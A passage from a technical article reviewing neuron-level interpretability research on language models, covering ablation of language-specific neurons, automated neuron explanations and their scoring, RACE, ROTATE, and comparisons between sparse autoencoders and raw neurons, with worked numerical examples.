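The clearest case is Go, where zeroing 315 neurons nearly eliminated correct Go programs but left Java unchanged and reduced Python by less than two points. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zeroing 6,110 Go neurons reduced Go from 71.3% to 4.3%. Java also fell by about ten points and Python by more than five, but zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered both at least as much. Some damage was expected because the score already estimates the effect of zeroing, so the informative result is the difference between languages.

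By that standard, the Python neurons are not selective in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them reduced the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, a larger drop than zeroing the JavaScript neurons caused. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zeroing the Python neurons hardly affected the JavaScript score, so which languages share neurons depends on the model.

### Zeroing the neurons that all programming languages share

Yin and colleagues also zeroed neurons that were strongly active in all five languages. They selected 1.04% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons with the entropy score and 0.88% with their own score. In both cases, the model then solved no problems in any language. They concluded that these neurons encode universal programming constructs.

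The first of these experiments had no random control. In the second, zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced the model's scores by 54–77%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zeroing 0.59% of neurons also reduced every score to zero, and the random control reduced them by 49–69%. Much of the drop in scores therefore doesn't depend on which neurons the researchers chose.

In tests of code generation, a small amount of general damage can also look like the loss of a whole ability. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, any wrong token makes it fail, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with 99% probability writes a correct program 37% of the time. At 95% per token, it does so only 0.6% of the time.

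The result could count as evidence about meaning only if disabling an equal number of random neurons left most of the model's coding ability intact. Those random neurons would also have to match the shared ones in activation strength and layer, because disabling neurons selected for large activations and large gradients should do more damage than disabling random ones, whatever the neurons represent.

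The experiment measured only code, so even a matched control wouldn't show that the neurons are specific to programming. If the model also lost the ability to write ordinary English, the neurons would be necessary for writing in general.

Zeroing can also mislead when a neuron is always active. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every token carries no information about the text, but later layers have learned to work with that constant input, so removing it could seriously harm the model's performance. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would keep the constant and remove only the variation between texts. If the model still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the neurons carry meaning.

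It is also unclear how many of these units are neurons in the usual sense. The percentages imply about 1.37 million units in Llama-3.1-8B, three times its number of feed-forward neurons, and Yin and colleagues also zeroed units in attention layers. What an individual attention dimension represents can differ between copies of a model that compute the same function. The shared set may also include components like the massive values in queries and keys, which Jin and colleagues linked to contextual knowledge.

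### Language and culture

In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that might explain why models answer questions about a culture better in its own language. They asked models everyday questions about different countries, such as the age at which children start preschool, in different languages. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. Scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in the local language, but those on questions about Iran were about one point lower in Persian than in English.

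To compare neurons, the researchers asked the same question in English and in another language and recorded which neurons were strongly active during each answer. The specialised share is the fraction of neurons active in the other language that were not active in English:

$$p = \frac{|N_{\text{other}} \setminus N_{\text{English}}|}{|N_{\text{other}}|}$$

If a question activates 200 neurons in Chinese and 140 of these are also active in English, the share not active in English is 60/200, or 0.30. This share tended to be higher for questions about the language's own culture than for the same questions about the United States. Ying and colleagues think that this difference could explain the better answers, and that the share could help developers track a model's multilingual ability during training.

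The finding is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because the words of an answer affect which neurons are active. If a model answers a question about China correctly in Chinese but incorrectly in English, the two answers will activate different neurons because their content differs. Questions about the United States may produce the same answer in both languages more often, which would lower the share of specialised neurons. Comparing only questions with the same answer in both languages would remove this explanation, and zeroing the specialised neurons would show whether the better answers depend on them.

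## Describing neurons from the texts that activate them

Searching for neurons by concept, such as sentiment or language, only works for concepts that researchers already have in mind. They can instead start with a neuron and describe whatever activates it. Geva's students did this by hand for 160 memory keys, but GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 feed-forward neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of each one and then tested the descriptions automatically.

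### From excerpts to a score

This method uses GPT-4 as both an explainer and a simulator. The explainer receives text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. Each line of its prompt holds one token and its activation, according to EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper version of the method. The simulator receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

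The score is the correlation between real and predicted activations. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \;\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one description as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Suppose the simulator applies it to "A film star opened the show", with these invented activations:

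| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus average (3) | Predicted minus average (2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| film | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| star | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| opened | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| show | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 42, and the squared differences add up to 72 and 32, so the score is $42/\sqrt{72 \times 32} = 42/48 = 0.875$. Correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions of 0, 6, 2, 0, 0 and 4 would have scored exactly 1, even though each nonzero prediction is a third too low.

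Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts might not activate a given neuron at all. Bills and colleagues therefore computed many scores on five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones, pooling all the tokens. With this pooling, it is possible to score well without predicting anything about individual words. For example, if the neuron is silent throughout a second six-token excerpt, predicting 1 for every token of the first excerpt and 0 for every token of the second gives a score of 0.52.

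In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried this on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The published files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. A rule that predicted activity on those five, regardless of their text, scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, and it uses the order of the excerpts, which carries no information about the neuron. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.2 is weak evidence that an explanation describes its neuron.

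### Scores across GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In their summary of the work in *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note that scores fell with depth. By layer 10 of 48, the average was only 0.147. The method also did worse on larger models, and OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to describe.

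Some of the low scores are due to the explainer's limitations. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people, and more capable explainers got higher scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

But better explainers may not be enough, because a single neuron may have no short description. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that were easy to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to match the simulator's predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the single neurons. A high score is expected because the search optimized for it, but it shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions in this layer well.

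### What the strongest excerpts leave out

Even a high-scoring description can be wrong about much of what a neuron does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other things that activated the neuron.

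On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). The two terms are swapped for Gurnee's probes, where the neuron predicts the concept. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired in a sentence with "Wednesday" but not in one with "Thursday". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

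Among these 300 high-scoring descriptions, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it didn't help identify which descriptions were more accurate. The audit was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from strong activations. Still, a description such as "days of the week" seems to imply that the neuron responds to Thursday.

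Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong description can score perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain "2000", so the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

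As with Geva's memory keys, the strongest excerpts don't show what a neuron responds to at middling activations. Several studies of image models have examined this middle range. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that descriptions fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to them. This is partly because of the image collection. If only 0.2% of the images show lighthouses, most of the top 1% must show something else, even for a perfect lighthouse neuron. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that was visible in images with middling activations but not in those with the strongest activations.

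The choice of texts also affects what a neuron appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a different meaning in each of three text collections. A researcher who used only one collection would have found a convincing pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

### Neurons with several meanings

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) gives the example of neuron 136 in an image model, a polysemantic neuron that activates most strongly for snow and more weakly for dogs. Methods that use only the images with the highest activations describe it as a snow neuron. Their descriptions leave out dogs, although a description covering both would be accurate.

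Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, replace the single description with several. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes several broad descriptions of a neuron from its strongest excerpts.
2. GPT-4o splits these into separate conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. An embedding model turns each condition into a vector. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the one nearest the centre of each group represents it.
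4. GPT-4o refines each representative for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight new versions and keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

The researchers tested this on 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. The simulator was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task. The table gives ranges across the four layers.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after | Gain |
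|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | about 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement over single-pass descriptions, but the "before" scores come from their own method without its last step. The gain therefore measures only the effect of refinement, not the benefit of having several descriptions. They also show their descriptions side by side with those from an earlier single-description method, but they don't score that comparison. If they used the same texts to choose among the new versions and to report the final score, some of the gain would also be luck, since the best of up to 40 attempts will tend to fit those texts by chance.

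The number of meanings is uncertain too, because the method clusters the wording of GPT-4o's conditions instead of the texts or activations. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the three final descriptions are the token "Rolla", names of towns known for a particular institution or event, and names of any populated place in the world. Rolla is a town in Missouri with a university, so these look like one meaning described at three levels of breadth. The earlier method's single description, names of US cities associated with universities, may be more useful. The researchers also chose the neurons that fired most often in each layer, which may have more meanings than most neurons.

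### Measures that disagree

Feldhus and Kopf sort the measures of a good description into five groups:

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted and real activations | The result also depends on the simulator |
| Input-based | Activations on texts that fit the description and texts that don't | The result depends on which texts researchers choose |
| Output-based | The description and what happens to the output when the activation changes | The neuron may have little effect alone |
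| Semantic similarity | The description and a known correct label | Few neurons have such a label |
| Human judgement | The description and people's reading of the examples | People usually see only the strongest examples |

Measures within one group can also favour different descriptions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In this table, overlap is the number of pictures that fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

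| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on all texts about pets and no others, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, because both cover every text that activates the neuron. "Dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on precision, because the neuron activates on every text they cover. Asking people whether a description fits the strongest examples measures only recall, so it rewards descriptions that are too broad. The labels that graduate students gave to memory keys in Geva et al.'s study have this problem.

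Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. One randomly removes half of a correct description's labels, and the other adds labels that don't belong. A measure passes if its score falls. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, so the formula that Bills and colleagues used is sound, but their choice of excerpts makes it unreliable.

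Newer tests also have weaknesses. In fuzzing, a language model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored results for 500 sparse autoencoder features, which are learned combinations of neurons. In most excerpts that activated a feature, the token that activated it most strongly was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, but a rule that only counted them did almost as well.

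The language models rarely seemed to follow the middle-token cue, so their answers may still reflect the descriptions. Chen proposed checking this by shuffling the descriptions among the features. On excerpts cut at random places, one simulator scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. At least for these features, the descriptions contained information about when a feature is active.

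### Predicting a neuron and knowing its effect

A high simulation score shows that the description lets someone predict when the neuron fires on texts like those in the test. It doesn't show what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Such a neuron could make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences.

Bills and colleagues also tried a score based on the output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. With $D$ for the average change in the probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), the score is

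$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.005 and the constant average changes it by 0.02, the score is 0.75. This score gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's output. But it doesn't show which words the neuron makes more likely, so even with a good score, either explanation of the full-stop neuron could still be right. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, and the researchers mostly used correlation instead.

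Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects more directly, using prompts that GPT-2 XL can complete, such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron described as responding to years supplies the year in the answer, then replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this effect. The descriptions may still be true, since many other neurons can carry the same year, but a description of what activates a neuron is a poor guide to where an edit would work.

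*ADAG* (2026) describes the text that activates a neuron separately from the neuron's effect on the next token. A language model writes the second description from prompts and possible next tokens, with each token scored from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. This description would distinguish a neuron that promotes capitalized words after a full stop from one that doesn't.

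### Neurons that contribute consistently

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by how strongly and consistently they contribute to their layer's output in one domain, such as programming. The method starts from what neurons add to the residual stream and doesn't produce descriptions. It addresses another limit of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, which can't show whether the neuron matters throughout a domain or only in a few texts.

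Let $\hat d$ be the layer's output on a token, rescaled to length 1. The contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$e_j = a_j\,(w^{out}_j \cdot \hat d)$$

The neurons' contributions add up to the length of the layer's output. In the three-neuron layer for "She poured a cup of", the output was (2, 1), with length 2.24. Neuron 1 added (2, 0) and neuron 2 added (0, 1), so their contributions are 1.79 and 0.45.

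RACE then combines a neuron's contributions over $n$ tokens. It treats them as noisy measurements of an unknown average and starts from the assumption that this average is near zero. With $\bar e$ for the observed average and $S$ for the sum of squared differences from it, the estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\mu = \frac{n\,\bar e}{n+1} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1 + \frac{S}{2} + \frac{n\,\bar e^{\,2}}{2(n+1)}}{\left(1+\frac{n}{2}\right)(n+1)}$$

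The score is $\mu - t\sigma$, or zero if that is negative. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and makes the score a cautious lower estimate (95% confidence). Suppose one neuron contributes 2 on each of eight tokens, while another contributes 8 on two tokens and nothing on the other six. Both average 2, but the first scores 1.33 and the second scores zero.

The penalty for unsteadiness almost disappears with more tokens. If the same patterns continued over 80,000 tokens, the scores would be about 2.00 and 1.98. The penalty reflects uncertainty about the average contribution, and a large sample can give a precise average even for a neuron that fires in bursts. On large samples, RACE scores therefore depend much more on the average contribution than on its consistency.

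To test the rankings, Wang and colleagues zeroed high-scoring feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B. They chose the neurons using MBPP+, a set of programming problems. In one version, they skipped neurons that also scored highly on Wikipedia text. Accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Nothing zeroed | Top 5 neurons per layer | Top 1% per layer, skipping Wikipedia neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 82.3 | 74.3 | 3.2 |
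| HumanEval+ (programming) | 83.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.8 | 85.4 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 87.3 | 82.8 | 75.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5 | 45.0 | 52.5 |

The last column is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter much more for programming than for the other subjects. The middle column is harder to interpret. The model still solves 74% of one set of programming problems, so its complete failure on the other set may come from something narrower than a loss of programming ability, such as the format of the answers. Ranking neurons by their plain average contribution gave nearly the same result, as expected if the penalty matters little.

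Scoring with RACE adds about 0.6 times the compute of running the model, while the two gradient-based methods in the comparison add about 144 times. In attention layers, RACE's rankings had weaker and less specific effects.

Wang and colleagues also targeted a coding habit, the use of Python comprehensions, which are a compact way of writing loops. They looked for neurons that contribute to comprehensions and zeroed ten per layer. The number of MBPP+ answers that used a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Of those 16 programs, 87.5% worked, compared with 92.7% of the original 55. These percentages leave out the programs that no longer used comprehensions, so they don't show whether the model switched to ordinary loops that worked.

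## Whole neurons compared with features extracted from them

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. If so, researchers would learn more by looking for those directions than by interpreting neurons one at a time. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding them, but their advantage over plain neurons is smaller than early work suggested. Two studies from 2026 look for meaning in the weights instead, one by splitting a neuron's weights into parts and the other by testing single weights.

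### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative as in a gated layer. It needs to represent three features of a text: chess, recipes and tax law. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

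A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. Any two of the directions interfere, with a dot product of −0.5. A text about chess alone gives the activations (1, 0), whose dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only chess, so the interference does no harm.

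A text about both chess and recipes gives (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model detects both features at half strength. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and the model detects nothing.

Sharing neurons works well when features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only 0.03%. A layer that gave each neuron its own feature would represent two features perfectly but miss the third in 1% of texts, so sharing causes errors about 30 times less often. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, both arrangements would cause errors equally often.

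Larger layers have much less interference. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so a layer can hold many more than 1,024 features if only a few are active at once.

In the example, neuron 2 is positive for recipes and negative for tax law, and neuron 1 responds to all three topics. The neurons look polysemantic when described separately, although each feature has its own direction. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the summed activations of three neurons identified "social security".

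### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while the language model itself stays fixed. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{enc} + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat x = f\, W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Each number in $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{dec}$ is its direction. There are usually more features than $x$ has dimensions. A common training loss is

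$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. Other versions set a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

The recipe text in the example shows why the penalty favours the right directions. Its activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Describing them along the two neuron axes takes strengths that add up to 1.37, while describing them along the recipe direction takes a strength of only 1. The penalty also makes the autoencoder leave out weak features, so it never reconstructs its input perfectly.

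Early studies reported that these features were highly interpretable, and that changing one could strengthen or remove the corresponding behaviour. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists several later results that weaken the case for these features. Simple methods steered models better than autoencoder features did, and ordinary probes on raw activations sometimes beat classifiers built on the features. Autoencoders also found seemingly meaningful features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, so the apparent meaning of those features must come from the text or the autoencoder.

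### Neurons on tests made for autoencoders

A feed-forward layer has the same form as an autoencoder's output, because its activations can serve as feature strengths and its memory values as directions. Ye and colleagues therefore ran ordinary neurons through SAEBench, a public set of tests for autoencoders. They tested every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and compared the neurons with existing autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs. They also tested a sparse version that kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token.

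The tests measure different things:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the features reconstruct.
- Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", is split over extra features. Lower is better.
- Sparse probing follows Gurnee and colleagues in predicting a property, such as sentiment, from a few features.
- For auto-interpretation, GPT-4o describes a feature from texts that activate it, then predicts which of 14 other texts also do.
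- RAVEL tries to edit one attribute of something, such as Japan's capital. Causality is the share of edits that work, and isolation is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, such as Japan's continent.
- Spurious correlation removal zeroes 20 features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

In each cell below, the first number is for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and the second for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B:

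| Test | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.70 / 0.59 | 1 / 1 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 1 / 1 |
| Absorption | 0.087 / 0.097 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.007 / 0.002 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 / 0.879 | 0.827 / 0.876 | 0.768 / 0.832 | 0.798 / 0.837 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.782 / 0.817 | 0.710 / 0.751 | 0.772 / 0.807 | 0.679 / 0.656 |
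| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 / 0.993 | 0.952 / 0.955 | 0.943 / 0.954 | not reported |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.012 / 0.007 | 0.009 / 0.006 | not reported |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 / 0.219 | 0.041 / 0.048 | 0.045 / 0.030 | 0.004 / 0.053 |

The autoencoders score higher than the neurons on auto-interpretation and on removing spurious correlations. Their score on the second test is more than four times as high, but Ye and colleagues found that scores on it can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features they zeroed. On sparse probing, the autoencoders are slightly ahead in the table, although the neurons are equal or slightly better according to the paper's text.

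Whole neurons score better than extracted features on explained variance and absorption, but these results are weak evidence about meaning. Neurons explain all of the layer's variance by definition, because they make up the layer. Their absorption score is almost zero, but so is an untrained network's.

The RAVEL results are also less informative than they look. Almost no edit worked with either method, and an edit that has no effect leaves the other attributes unchanged, so isolation was bound to be high.

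### How close the description scores are

Ye and colleagues say that exactly two of the 14 texts in the auto-interpretation test activate the feature. Always answering "no" would then be right 86% of the time, which is better than any score in the table. The scores are useful only for comparing methods, and the untrained network is a good baseline. In Gemma, the autoencoder scored 0.10 above this baseline and the full set of neurons only 0.03. In Llama, the autoencoder scored 0.16 above it and the neurons 0.10.

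The ten strongest neurons alone are nearly as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features, but they account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, and they do worse than the untrained network on sparse probing. The full set of neurons is about as good as the autoencoder for probing but harder to describe. An untrained network limited to its ten strongest neurons would have been a useful further control.

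Ye and colleagues point out that most differences between methods are much smaller than the variation between runs and settings. The tests could therefore have missed a real difference, so their results don't show that the methods are equal.

One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each most strongly:

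| Source | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder, a network trained to imitate the feed-forward layer, had the most readable features, mainly because more of them followed surface patterns. Only one judge rated the features, with 50 from each source, so small differences mean little. The high number of unreadable autoencoder features is more likely to reflect a real difference.

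### What this does to the case against neurons

The case for replacing neurons with extracted features is that neurons mix unrelated features and autoencoders separate them. These results mainly weaken the claim about autoencoders. They don't show that each neuron has one clear meaning, since the judge found no pattern in 72% of them. Researchers who propose a new way of extracting features now have whole neurons as a baseline to beat, which needs no extra training and has no reconstruction error.

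Ye and colleagues also count a feature as active only when its activation is positive, so a description can score well even if it ignores a gated neuron's negative activations.

Similar scores could mean that both methods find the same features, so Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' memory values with the transcoder's directions. Only 527 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 41% of the 9,216 neurons and 66% of the 16,384 transcoder features, the closest match had a similarity below 0.3. They could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler features or produced features that the layer doesn't use.

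Superposition also predicts low similarity. If a real feature is spread evenly over 16 neurons whose memory values are at right angles to each other, its similarity to each is 0.25. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the transcoder.

In Pythia models, the auto-interpretation score fell slightly, from 0.727 to 0.693, as the number of neurons per layer rose from 2,048 to 20,480. If neurons are mixed because a layer has too few of them, wider layers might be easier to read, but the wider layers here belong to larger models, which probably have more features to store.

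Features can also seem to have causal effects when researchers measure the effects on a probe. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognize relations between words, such as "happy" being the opposite of "sad". In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the autoencoder features for a relation reliably pushed the probe towards that relation. However, they had chosen the features with the largest weights in a probe, so some effect was to be expected. They also did not test whether the model's own output changed.

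### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron but divide its weights into parts. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text to find these parts. It relies on vocabulary projection and on kurtosis, which is high when a few scores lie far from the rest. For a vector's scores $z$ over the vocabulary, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

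$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Suppose the vocabulary has ten words. If one word scores 9 and the others score −1, the kurtosis is 5.1. If half the words score 1 and the other half score −1, the kurtosis is −2. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero.

A vector with one clear meaning should favour a small group of words. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The check is partly circular because the concept neurons already stand out by their vocabulary projections.

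Given a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimizes

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $U$ is the output embedding matrix. The first term rewards vectors that make a few words stand out, and the second keeps $v$ close to $w$. The result is called a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then hides the words that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Without this step, repeated searches mostly found the same channel. With it, four runs from different random starting points gave channels with an average similarity of 0.9.

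The channels' top words are usually not the top words of the neuron itself. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top words ranked outside the neuron's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that channels reveal words that ordinary projection misses. But random words would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron's full weight vector ranks a typical channel word only slightly higher than a random one. The case for the channels therefore depends on how well they predict the neuron's behaviour.

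### One neuron with several channels

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a chat version of Gemma, illustrates the method. One channel of its gate vector favours time words such as "until", another favours words for negation and polarity such as "negative", and a third favours terms from graphical interface code.

The sign of the neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its up vector with the input. On a line of code full of comparisons and minus signs, the dot product was 1.76 and the activation was 2.76. On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", the dot product was −2.25 and the activation was −4.53.

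The output weights also have separate channels. A positive activation promotes "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets, while a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Someone who looked only at the highest activations would find the code but miss the time words.

To test the gate channels, the researchers had a language model write 40 sentences that fitted each channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the fitting sentences. The four channels they show for neuron 9005 all passed, but they chose these as examples of success. Across 100 random neurons per layer, the average share that passed was lower:

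| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Closest autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

More than half of the channels in Gemma therefore failed. The test is also fairly lenient. With 40 sentences on each side, a channel can pass with a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so its topic may raise its activation only a little.

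The comparison with autoencoders gives ROTATE an advantage, because ROTATE was designed for individual neurons, while the autoencoders learned to reconstruct the residual stream. The researchers used the autoencoder features that best matched each neuron's weights. ROTATE finds channels without any text, but the descriptions in this test also drew on texts that activated the neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel at a time from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on others. Some of this contrast follows from the arithmetic. For a channel $v$ of length 1 and an input $x$,

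$$\big(w - (w \cdot v)\,v\big) \cdot x = w \cdot x - (w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$$

The researchers assigned each text to the channel with the largest $v \cdot x$, so removing a channel tends to have the largest effect on the texts assigned to it. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that the activation falls almost to zero, so the size of the drop is still evidence for the method.

Channels also help describe a neuron's weaker activations. The researchers merged each neuron's channel descriptions into one and had a language model compare the result with descriptions from an activation-based method. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the channel descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100–500 by activation. Against a second method, which combined excerpts with vocabulary projection, they did about equally well on the texts that activated the neuron most strongly and better on texts that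 activated it less.

ROTATE can find only meanings that correspond to words, so it would miss a neuron that tracks position in the text or adjusts how confident the model is.

### Whether a single weight can have a meaning

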